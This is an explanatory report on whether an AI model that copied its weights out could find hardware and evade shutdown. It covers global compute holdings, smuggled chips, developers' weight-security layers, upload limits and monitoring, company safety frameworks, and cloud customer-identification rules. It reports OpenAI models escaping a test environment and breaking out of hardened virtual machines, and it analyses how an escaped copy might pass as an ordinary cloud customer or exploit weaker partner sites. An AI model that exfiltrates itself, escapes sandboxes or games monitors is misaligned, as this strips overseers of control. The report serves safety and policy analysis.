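In less than two years, the outside share fell from 37% to 29%, while the outside quantity grew almost sixfold. The last row is only an illustration, which assumes that the stock grows 2.6-fold in 2026, about the latest annual rate. At that pace, the five would have to own 89% of the world's AI computing power by the end of the year to keep the outside quantity at 5.8 million.

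The 71% share is therefore the wrong measure of whether a single escaped copy could find hardware to run on. It matters more if an escaped model tries to compete with its developer or train a successor, because the model would have to get much of the hardware for that from the five owners.

The calculation is too pessimistic in counting every chip outside the five companies as one a copy could run on. Many of those chips aren't for rent, many are busy, and some are in servers with too little memory or links that are too slow. But it is also too optimistic, because it assumes a copy couldn't run on any of the five companies' chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three largest cloud companies, Oracle mainly rents its chips out, and Google says about half of its computing for machine learning goes to its cloud business. Only Meta has no cloud division. A copy that could pass for an ordinary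 customer might do best with one of the largest cloud companies, which have the most machines to rent.

### Who holds the rest

At the end of 2025, the 5.8 million H100e outside the five divided up roughly like this:

| Holder | H100e |
|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 850,000 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 550,000 |
| Tesla (September 2025) | 120,000 |
| Chinese owners, from legal imports and domestic production | 1.2 million |
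| Chinese owners, from smuggling | 660,000 |
| Everyone else | 2.4 million |

The last row is the remainder after subtracting the others, so any error in them affects it too. Epoch AI knows of no complete breakdown of it.

CoreWeave is the largest of the neoclouds, newer companies that mostly rent out AI chips. It had 53,000 GPUs at the end of 2023 and about 520,000 two years later. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that is true of computing power, those 15 have fewer than 57,000 H100e each on average. A neocloud of that size could still hold almost 900 copies of the 5-trillion-parameter model.

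There are at least dozens of neoclouds, and they may own most of the Nvidia hardware in the last row. Some are part of what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", a marketing label for projects meant to give countries outside the US their own AI computing power. Sovereign AI brought in 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025. Companies usually own these projects, even though governments champion them. Nvidia lists Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK as the main sources of demand. A takedown would probably involve contacting more owners and dealing with more legal systems as a result, though cooperation seems likely because all five countries are on good terms with the US.

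Universities, national laboratories and ordinary companies hold an unknown part of the remainder. Some of the chips for rent are listed on marketplaces, which may own no chips themselves and only match customers with people who have spare machines. The company the customer pays may then have no access to the power switch. Larger clouds also rent out machines they do not own. Microsoft rents some from neoclouds and then rents them to its own customers, so a chip's owner may be two contracts away from the person using it.

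xAI and Tesla are different, since they bought their chips mainly for their own work. A stranger couldn't simply have rented a server at Colossus in 2025. But that can change quickly, and SpaceXAI now rents out part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Customers that large are easy to identify, at least.

### Smuggled chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have moved many there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

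The researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. On the supply side, they added up the chips that indictments and press investigations described as missing or diverted, which came to almost 300,000 H100e. They then adjusted for possibly false allegations and for undetected smuggling, with a central guess that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, and got a median of 530,000. On the buyers' side, they multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the amount each one probably sells, and got 700,000. The two estimates agree fairly well, but both depend heavily on guesses about what investigators missed.

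In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company that sent them on to China. Chips may be easier to govern than software, but the US government seems to have lost track of hundreds of thousands of H100e, despite having criminal penalties and a single dominant manufacturer to work with. Nobody outside the new owner's circle can tell what a missing chip is running.

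Chinese dealers often sell chips in small batches. One told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. A batch of 300 H100s, if properly connected, could hold four copies of the 5-trillion-parameter model.

Still, smuggled chips are probably a poor refuge for a model acting alone, because their owner paid well above the normal price and presumably wants to use them. They matter more if the owner takes the weights, since that owner has no reason to comply with an American takedown request. The Chinese government could still act against a Chinese host, and it might have its own reasons to want a rogue model shut down.

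### What a shortage changes

AI hardware was scarce in May 2026, when Epoch AI noted that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% since the start of the year and suggested that the most likely cause was OpenAI and Anthropic buying up capacity. Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 will cost it up to $15 billion a year. When customers are renting whole data centers, far less hardware is available to a newcomer than the 4.6 million H100e in the calculation, though nobody seems to have measured how much less.

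A shortage should also make theft of computing time easier to notice. An eight-chip H100 server earns its owner about $192,000 a year at $2.74 per chip-hour. If a copy uses one without paying, the owner loses money that another customer would have spent. A copy that pays for its computing time doesn't cause this loss.

Even fully booked hardware isn't always busy. Epoch AI reports that large AI data centers typically average 60 to 80% of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance. The owner gets paid for a rented machine whether or not it is in use, so the tenant has more reason than the owner to notice an unexplained job. But a very large tenant might not notice it from the cost alone. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even at Amazon's list price, the 64 H100s in the worked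 example would add less than 0.01% to that bill.

Large tenants may soon matter even more. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15 to 20% of the world's running AI hardware at the end of 2025. In what Epoch AI calls a naive illustration, they start at 20% and their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples, which brings their share to about 80% within five years. Everyone else would then have much less hardware to rent, and cloud companies would have fewer customers to track. But most of the machines that could run an escaped copy would already be rented by OpenAI and Anthropic, and those two companies would be largely responsible for noticing it.

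## How developers keep model weights inside their own systems

A model trying to escape has to copy its weights out of its developer's systems before it needs outside hardware. Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, knew of one clear case, and possibly a second, in which a leading model's weights leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta and Mistral, and people, rather than the models themselves, leaked the weights.

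Developers designed most of their weight security with human thieves in mind. Much of it should also hold back a model that tries to copy itself, but some of it works less well against a model that the company has already given access to its systems.

### Access, storage, traffic and alarms

Weight security comes in layers, so that a thief who gets through one still faces the others.

The first layer of protection limits who can read the file containing the weights. Hardly anyone needs to read it, because people can use, test and study a model by sending it prompts. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy history that in October 2024 it planned to remove permanent, high-privilege access to weights. An employee who needed access would have to give a reason, confirm the request on a hardware device and get a colleague's approval, and the permission would expire. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance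 Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, states that OpenAI also requires several people to approve access to unreleased weights.

OpenAI encrypts weights on disk and while they travel between machines. But a chip can't do arithmetic on encrypted numbers in the ordinary way, so the weights have to be readable somewhere while the model runs. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by decrypting data only inside protected hardware, where even the machine's administrator can't read it. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the company's old security targets, lists a study of using confidential computing throughout model development as a candidate project in February 2026, but Anthropic chose two other projects in April. Lisa Thiergart said in her 2025 talk *Security* that researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops, though she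 expected companies to end that.

OpenAI also restricts outbound traffic by default from the sandboxes (closed-off software environments) where it runs its models. It tightened these rules after its models got out of a test environment in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new network controls that should keep a single compromised program or supporting service from reaching the internet or other internal networks.

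The last layer of defense is detection. Companies log every access to the weights and search the logs for unusual patterns. Anthropic also planned to leave fake model weights on its systems as bait. Nobody has a good reason to open these files, so an alarm triggered by opening one should almost never be false.

In the spring of 2026, a few contractors at outside data-labelling companies got past some of these layers at Anthropic. They used a flaw to get a key that let them send prompts to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's monitoring did not detect the access, but the company contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip. Nobody took any weights, because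 the layers that separate using a model from copying it held.

### RAND's five levels

Companies, policymakers and outside critics now mostly describe weight security on a scale from RAND's 2024 study. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and searched for evidence that attackers had used each method in the real world. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, puts the total at 38 distinct types of attack. The experts estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. RAND then set five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should be able to stop:

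| Level | Attackers the measures should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who attack opportunistically |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

None of the five categories covers AI models. A model trying to copy itself could presumably fall anywhere on the scale, depending on its hacking ability and how much access it already has.

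It's hard to tell how secure the leading companies are, because no independent body seems to have published ratings of them and the companies don't publicize their weaknesses. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working toward SL5, guessed in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3. She thought the most advanced might meet some of SL4, and that some companies were much lower.

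Anthropic's public standard fits her estimate. In May 2025 Anthropic began applying its ASL-3 protections, more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. This resembles SL3, except that Anthropic had just excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people with access to the systems that process weights. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), updated in October 2026, still describes ASL-3 as the protection its most powerful models have. The company also aims to complete "a strong majority" of its listed security improvements by July 2027.

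SL5 remains a research project. Thiergart's group, with about 40 people from across the industry, wanted to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years. She thought it would require much simpler computer systems, possibly cut off entirely from outside networks, as well as vetted suppliers and staff and substantial government help. She wasn't sure a company could keep serving customers at that level. She also thought the work had started about three years late.

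In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible in the next one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October, it had built prototype environments to find out how much they would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had done little work on the corresponding physical security. OpenAI has also moved toward isolation, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and testing new models.

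A fair guess for late 2026 is that the most careful companies meet SL3 and a few of the requirements for higher levels. This guess depends heavily on what the companies have chosen to publish.

### Why file size helps the defender

Frontier model weights take up terabytes, and a thief has to move nearly all of them to have a working model. Most stolen data is much smaller. An email archive or a company's source code can leave a network in seconds, and an upload of that size is hard to spot among ordinary traffic.

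If the defender caps the rate at which data can leave, the shortest possible transfer time is

time = file size ÷ upload limit

With a limit of 10 MB per second, 5 TB takes 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days. Other sizes and limits give:

| Weights | 100 MB per second | 10 MB per second | 1 MB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 TB | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 5.8 days |
| 1 TB | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
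| 5 TB | 14 hours | 5.8 days | 58 days |

These times assume that the thief can use the company's whole connection. The company's own traffic would slow the theft and give the defender more time to notice it.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) takes the idea further. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, asks whether a company could limit the total data leaving the machines that run a model so tightly that the weights couldn't get out even if attackers controlled every computer inside. This would work only if the model's answers to customers added up to less data than the weights, or at least not vastly more. Greenblatt thinks this is plausible for a company's best model, because if answering customers were going to take far more computing than training did, the company would usually do better to spend more on training. He concludes that a top model's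 lifetime output would probably be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than its weights. Cheaper models get much heavier use for their size, so the scheme protects them less.

He also suggested ways to send less data out. The prompts and most of a model's intermediate reasoning can stay inside. Another method uses a second, weaker model that the company wouldn't much mind losing, trained to imitate the strong one. Copies of the weak model sit on both sides of the boundary. The strong model's side sends only the information needed to correct the weak model's guesses, and the other side rebuilds the full answer for the customer. Predictable words then take almost no data to send.

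Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 rack can generate 400,000 tokens per second from a 1-trillion-parameter model, which gives a rough idea of whether a limit on outgoing data could work in 2026. At about four bytes of plain text per token, one rack produces 1.6 MB per second, so a limit of 10 MB per second would allow only six racks. A thousand racks would need 1.6 GB per second, and a limit that high would let 5 TB out in under an hour. Greenblatt's most optimistic guess is that his compression scheme could shrink a token to a tenth of a bit, in which case the same thousand racks would need just 5 MB per second. Whether the proposal can serve as a guarantee therefore depends almost entirely on how well the compression works, and Greenblatt called himself "radically uncertain" about that.

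He estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply guarantee that nobody gets the weights out over the network, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defense. He noted that he isn't a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the post. One advantage of his plan is that the limits can be very simple to enforce. Several independent devices, built from different hardware and kept off the internet, could each count the data on the outgoing cable, and the cable itself could be physically unable to carry more than a slow stream. Somebody who had taken over the building's computers would still have to get past those devices.

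Upload limits can't prevent every misuse, since attackers who control the machines could run the model there, unmonitored, without moving the weights. They also don't protect small secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach to the techniques behind AI models, and points out that a person can pass some of these on in a brief conversation.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the environments that hold its model weights. Security systems can block the flow when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become low enough that stealing weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had "significantly compromised" its systems. As a side benefit, setting the limits had forced the company to learn where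 its data was going. Anthropic hasn't published the limits, which is sensible, but outsiders therefore can't work out how long it would take to transfer its models' weights.

Research from January 2026, Brown, Rivera and colleagues' *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that weights are more compressible than estimates like these assume. The paper tests three defenses:

- Developers can train or alter a model so that its weights are harder to compress.
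- They can keep rearranging the weights in ways that leave the model's behavior unchanged, so that pieces copied at different times don't fit together.
- They can hide a forensic watermark in the weights, which identifies the owner if a copy turns up later.

Brown and colleagues found the watermark the most promising because it is cheap and reasonably robust. It doesn't stop a theft, but it could be very useful afterward. A cloud company that found a suspicious model on its machines could use the watermark to find out whose model it was, provided the company could see the weights and the developer was willing to help.

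### Copies in other companies' buildings

These measures apply to a particular set of machines, but popular models run in many places. A developer that serves customers through three cloud companies, each with several regions, needs a full copy of the weights at every site. Each site has its own staff and connections to the outside.

A simple calculation gives a feel for the effect. If every site had an independent 1% chance per year of losing the weights, the chance of at least one loss would be

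1 − 0.99ⁿ

for *n* sites. That is about 5% for 5 sites and 18% for 20. The 1% is made up, and the sites wouldn't really be independent. If they all ran the same software, one flaw might open all of them at once. But the direction is right. A company can afford guards, special cables and constant inspection at two or three sites much more easily than at twenty.

Concentrated hosting therefore helps at this stage too, as long as the weights are stored at only a few sites. Having few owners doesn't guarantee this, since one cloud company can hold copies in a dozen regions.

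Outside hosts also make it harder to decide who counts as an insider. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, which promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run machines that hold Claude's weights, and Habryka argued that an espionage team at one of these companies would have almost unlimited physical access to them if a senior executive backed it.

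Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that ASL-3 protections covered every cloud environment. His colleague Holden Karnofsky said instead that this threat was out of scope because the policy excluded sophisticated insiders. Habryka objected that hardly anyone would read "insiders" to include another company's employees. He put the number of sophisticated insiders at perhaps 50 to 100 on his own reading and 2,000 to 3,000 on Karnofsky's. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights, but Habryka's point was that people can gain access to a machine without being authorized to read what is on it.

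Neither Habryka nor Karnofsky thought a cloud partner was likely to steal the weights. Habryka gave about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year, and Karnofsky thought it less likely. Their dispute matters for self-exfiltration mainly because it shows how little outsiders know about a partner's controls. Those controls are important because a model trying to escape would have no reason to choose the developer's best-guarded site over a partner's weaker one.

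Developers are also starting to run more of their own hardware. In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for physical security and the security of its computing platform because it was building data centers and renting more machines without a cloud company's software on them. This gives Anthropic more control over who gets near the weights, but it also has to take on work that Amazon and Google have been doing for many years.

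### When the model is an employee

An outside hacker has to break in, find the weights and get them out, and could set off an alarm at each step. A model that works as an engineer inside the company already has an account, and it routinely reads internal code, starts jobs and moves files, so the early stages of an escape could look like its normal work.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into Anthropic's production systems, according to the company's August 2026 risk report. Some of that code presumably supports the security systems. A rule that two people must approve access depends on the two judging independently, so two sessions of the same model would be a poor substitute. A tired human who approves whatever the model has written may not be much better.

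The number of sessions a company runs also makes defense harder. A human insider might consider stealing weights once in a career. If a model makes a serious attempt in only one session out of a million, a company that runs a million sessions a week should expect about one attempt a week.

In some respects a model is much easier to guard than a person. The company can record everything it does, read at least some of its reasoning, test it thousands of times in simulated situations and switch it off without notice. OpenAI's new monitoring system inspects a model's internal activity at every token it writes and passes anything worrying on for more thorough automated investigation. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the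 alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

An hour is short compared with the transfer times above. At 10 MB per second, 36 GB could leave in that time, less than 1% of a 5 TB model. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that OpenAI can stop a model's output in its research systems within 35 seconds of an instruction. About 350 MB would have left by then. These amounts are only illustrations, because OpenAI's actual upload limits aren't public. Slow uploads and fast alarms make each other more useful, and together they look like the strongest protection in this area.

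These safeguards depend on monitoring to raise an alert, however. Before the July incident, OpenAI's monitoring concentrated on the uses the company considered riskiest and didn't cover every training run in which models had tools. The barriers also had flaws. When OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new offline environments, the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. OpenAI found these flaws before resuming training, but the attackers were the same kind of model that the barriers are supposed to contain, and the next generation will probably be better at finding ways out.

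Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 1, 2027, with AI searching them for suspicious behavior by "insiders (both human and AI)". It calls this an "eyes on everything" state. To address tampering, the company has also built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. As part of that work, it now signs all its internal token traffic, which has already exposed one harmless glitch. The same kind of check might make theft harder by limiting a server's ways to send out anything other than genuine model output.

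Unlike most other controls, an upload limit works the same way whoever is sending the data. A model with a valid account and an excellent reputation still can't send 5 TB quickly over a slow connection. But it could try to get the limit changed, so the people who control the limit probably shouldn't rely on that model's code or advice.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's first safety policy, the 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, gave a model "which autonomously escapes during internal use" as one of two examples of the risks its containment measures were meant to address. The company also committed to pausing work on new models if it couldn't meet its own safety standards in time.

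The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) now sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research, but none specifically for self-replication. The closest is the threshold for misaligned AI, which concerns sabotage. A model that left quietly and did no harm at first might not clearly meet it.

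Version 3.4 also separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic itself will keep ASL-3 or better. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" only for the industry as a whole, at the thresholds for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons and for automated research. Anthropic's reason is that if one careful company stops and the others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis of the rewrite, notes that the old policy's pause commitment applied whatever other companies did, while some of the new measures depend on other companies taking part. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more critical, arguing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that if the recommendations describe what it would take to keep everyone safe, then anything less is by definition not enough.

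Anthropic's models may also become capable enough to need stronger security before its planned improvements are due. The company considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. That capability is one of the thresholds at which it would want the industry at about SL4. Its deadline for the long list of security improvements is July 2027, and it hasn't said that finishing the list would amount to SL4. It does expect to have met most of its goals by the time such models arrive.

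OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires its "High" standard of security for any model that reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. At the next threshold, Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach Critical, for its hacking ability. OpenAI had already paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer and put its largest planned run on hold, and it moved Astra's work into stricter environments. The rule therefore has some force, but OpenAI itself decides which safeguards are good enough and can end the halt by specifying them.

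OpenAI loosened its rule on replication in 2025. According to its framework's notes, autonomous replication and adaptation used to be part of a broader category called Model Autonomy, which the company had tracked since 2023. A high enough score in that category called for OpenAI to tailor its security to prevent exfiltration. In 2025 it kept self-improvement as a tracked category but moved replication to a list of research categories, which have no thresholds, on the grounds that its understanding of the threat wasn't mature enough. The "potential response" listed for replication is to turn it back into a tracked category. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) listed models that seek to replicate themselves among several new research categories, which could make the change sound like an addition.

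The new definition is also narrow. It counts replication only where the model's actions add up to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also excludes cases in which the model uses abilities from the tracked categories, so a model that hacked into servers to host its copies would fall under the cybersecurity category instead.

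One reasonable defense of the change is that a model good enough at hacking to escape will probably cross the cybersecurity threshold first, and that threshold requires tighter security, as it did with Astra. But the change removes any duty to act when a model becomes able to keep itself running on rented machines by doing honest work and paying in the ordinary way. The hosting argument is weakest in that case, because such a copy would look like a normal customer. The highest loss-of-control tier in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does include a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures", but OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

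Google DeepMind made a similar change slightly earlier. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware. The February 2025 version dropped that threshold. For its thresholds on misuse and automated AI research, it recommended security levels based on RAND's scale, which made its security aims easier to compare with other companies' aims than OpenAI's "High" standard is.

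It is doubtful how much any of this binds the companies. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 version clearly better than the old one, but complained that it generally doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, so it "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI is now replacing that version. It told Axios for *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dates from 2023. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that teaches models by trial and error. The framework that would make this a rule was still being written then, and it is unclear whether it will restore the threshold for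 replication.

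## Whether cloud providers would know who is renting

A model that got its weights past its developer's defenses would still need somewhere to run, and a rented machine is the simplest place. The company renting it out can switch it off, so the hosting argument depends on whether that company knows who its customer is. In the United States, where most of the hardware is, the law requires providers to learn little about their customers. The Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers in January 2024 but seems never to have finished the rule. Its export rule of November 2026 mainly concerns overseas data centers that serve companies from China and similar countries, and neither measure targets an American company renting eight servers.

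### What a provider checks and what it can see

A customer identification program is a provider's written procedure for finding out who its customers are. The idea comes from banking. Before opening an account, the provider collects a name, an address and payment details, checks them against documents or other records, and records the results. It also decides in advance what to do about a customer it can't identify, such as refusing the account or allowing limited use with closer monitoring.

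The provider learns much more by running the service. It knows which machines a customer has rented and for how long, because it bills for them, and it can measure how much power they draw and how much data goes in and out. It usually can't see what the work is, because customers encrypt their traffic and expect the provider to stay out of their machines. When a provider splits one computer among several customers, it controls the software their systems run on and could technically read their memory unless they use confidential computing. The provider can see less when a customer rents the whole machine.

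Suppose the 5-trillion-parameter model from the worked example were running on 64 rented H100s. The provider would see an account with eight servers, about 100 kilowatts of power use, a 5 TB transfer at the start, and then many small messages. A startup running a large open-weight model, such as Kimi K3, for its own customers would look much the same.

Automated screening would help, but escaped copies would be so rare that most alarms would be false. As a made-up example, a cloud company might have 10,000 customers of this size, one of which is an escaped copy. A test that catches 90% of copies and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers would flag about 100 honest customers, and probably the copy too. The company could investigate a hundred customers if it had a reason to, and much faster if it already knew who they were. Identification and workload screening are therefore more useful when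 combined.

### Large clouds, smaller clouds and marketplaces

There seems to be no systematic public comparison of how carefully providers check their customers, so this paragraph describes only the general pattern. The largest clouds tend to open ordinary accounts quickly and check customers more closely later. A new customer typically has to request a higher limit before starting eight top-end servers at once, and very large orders go through a sales team and a contract. These companies also have staff who look for fraud, since unpaid bills cost them money. But much of this checking is about whether the customer will pay, so a customer who pays on time gives them little reason to look further.

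The Commerce Department believed providers were already taking many of the steps it proposed in 2024, according to DWT (2024), a law firm's explanation of the proposal. That is probably truer of big providers than small ones.

Smaller clouds vary more in how well they know their customers. Some deal only with a few large customers on long contracts, and presumably know them well. Others let strangers sign up online. In a 2024 forum discussion, one participant mentioned renting three eight-chip H100 servers the week before with no identity check. Three such servers have enough memory to hold a 1-trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. This is a single anecdote from before the current shortage, which may have made sellers choosier.

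A marketplace for spare machines may have the customer's payment details, while the owner of the machine can shut it down but may know the customer only by a username. Reselling causes the same problem. Someone trying to stop a particular job might have to go through two or three companies to find one that knows the customer and another that can stop the job.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

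The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) is the most detailed official plan for closing these gaps. It would apply to every American person or company that offers cloud infrastructure and cover free trials as well as paid accounts. Each provider would have to find out whether a customer and its beneficial owners are "U.S. persons". A beneficial owner is someone who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25% of it.

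If any of them is foreign, the provider would have to collect this information before opening the account:

- the customer's name, its address and the places from which it will use the service
- its means of payment, down to the card number or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and a telephone number
- the internet addresses that people use to reach or manage the account, with the date and time of each visit (which the provider would obviously have to keep collecting afterward)

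The provider would then verify the customer's identity well enough to "form a reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. It would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used. Every year it would certify its program to the Commerce Department, including the number of foreign accounts it had not managed to verify.

These identity checks have no minimum size, which is helpful here because a foreign customer renting one server would get the same treatment as one renting a thousand. But the exemption for Americans is wide. "U.S. persons" include citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under American law and anybody located in the country, so a foreign student in Ohio would count as one. The provider must use "reasonable due diligence" to check anyone who claims to be a U.S. person, but once it is satisfied, it doesn't have to do anything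 more under the rule.

An AI model could not honestly pass an identity check, because the proposal defines a person as an individual or an entity, and an individual as a natural person. To run its own account, a model would need to use somebody else's identity or have somebody open the account for it.

Foreign resellers of American cloud services would need identification programs too. The American provider would have to give the Commerce Department a reseller's written program within ten days of a request. If the provider learned that a reseller wasn't following its program, it would have to take steps to close the reseller's account, and it would have 30 days to end the relationship if the reseller didn't fix the problem. DWT points out that the government could not directly enforce any of this against the reseller. Enforcement would depend on the American provider being willing to lose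 a customer. The rule would not cover a foreign cloud company that owned its chips and didn't resell American services.

The proposal would also require a provider to file a report within 15 days if it knew that a foreign customer was training, or could end up training, a large model useful for cyberattacks. The report would include the customer's identity, the estimated amount of computing, the start and end dates, the type of chip and how the customer protects the weights. The Commerce Department would later define in technical terms which models count.

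The proposal is meant to cover something like loss of control, since its definition of a dangerous model includes one that permits "the evasion of human control or oversight". But the duty to report arises from training, and an escaped copy only needs inference. If the copy fine-tuned itself, that might qualify, because the proposal defines training as any process by which a model learns from data. The customer would still have to be foreign, and the provider would have to know what was happening. The 15 days allowed for reporting is also a long time. Renting 64 H100s for that period would cost between $63,000 and $138,000 at the prices given earlier.

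The part of the proposal most useful against an escaped model may be one of its exemptions. A provider could avoid the identification rules by setting up an approved program against abuse. The provider would watch for warning signs such as suspicious identity documents, odd account activity or a report of a stolen account. It could then contact the customer, monitor the account more closely, suspend the account or call the police. The Commerce Department would also look favorably on providers that joined a consortium to share data about abuse. These measures depend on customers' behavior rather than their nationality, so an American front company could trigger them.

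The rule appears to be unfinished as of December 2026, since members of Congress were still introducing bills that year to require or encourage much of what it would have done. In March 2025, more than a year after publication, it was still only a proposal. By then President Trump had revoked part of its legal basis, the Biden administration's executive order on AI, although the identity checks also rest on an order that Trump issued in January 2021.

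### Bills in Congress

Representative Josh Gottheimer drafted one of those bills in January (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. If a customer had ties to a "specified foreign entity", a category borrowed from tax law, the provider would also have to notify the intelligence agencies and the government's cybersecurity agency. The bill's title refers to foreigners training AI models, but the verification requirement doesn't mention training, so it would presumably also cover foreign customers who only run them. It would not cover domestic customers. The bill also calls for a study of whether the government could screen customers in advance. There is no sign that the bill has advanced.

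In June, Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need" to report. If he is right that they lack it now, a provider may hesitate to tell the government about a suspicious AI tenant, though that problem would be easy to fix.

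The Remote Access Security Act has got further. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 and sent it to the Senate, where it went to the banking committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. By mid-November the Senate had not passed it. The bill would extend export controls to remote access, which the summary in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* describes as a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network. The government could then treat renting a chip somewhat like buying one. A provider would need to know whether a customer was foreign, but again would have little reason to investigate an American one.

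### Identity conditions on chip exports

U.S. export law used to have a large gap for rented computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, decided in 2009 that selling computing power over the internet wasn't subject to its rules, and said so again in 2014. The law firm Wiley recounts this in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced American chip could therefore rent one in a third country.

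The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed the gap on November 19, 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center if the sender knows that the center will provide a significant amount of computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Data centers and chip exporters must check their customers' identity and ownership. Data centers that start serving such companies later also need a license, and those already serving them have 90 days to get one. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt.

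This rule is in force and covers running models as well as training them, which makes it more relevant to an escaped copy than most of the others. But it applies only above a threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the figure as 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across linked data centers. The unit is calculated as

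performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 16,000. The threshold therefore equals about 750 H100s. The 64 H100s in the worked example have a combined score of about 1 million, or about a twelfth of the threshold.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) had already set up a faster route for shipping chips to pre-approved data centers in certain countries. In both cases, the government's leverage comes from controlling the supply of chips. A data center that wants to buy newer chips later has a good reason to find out who is using the ones it already has.

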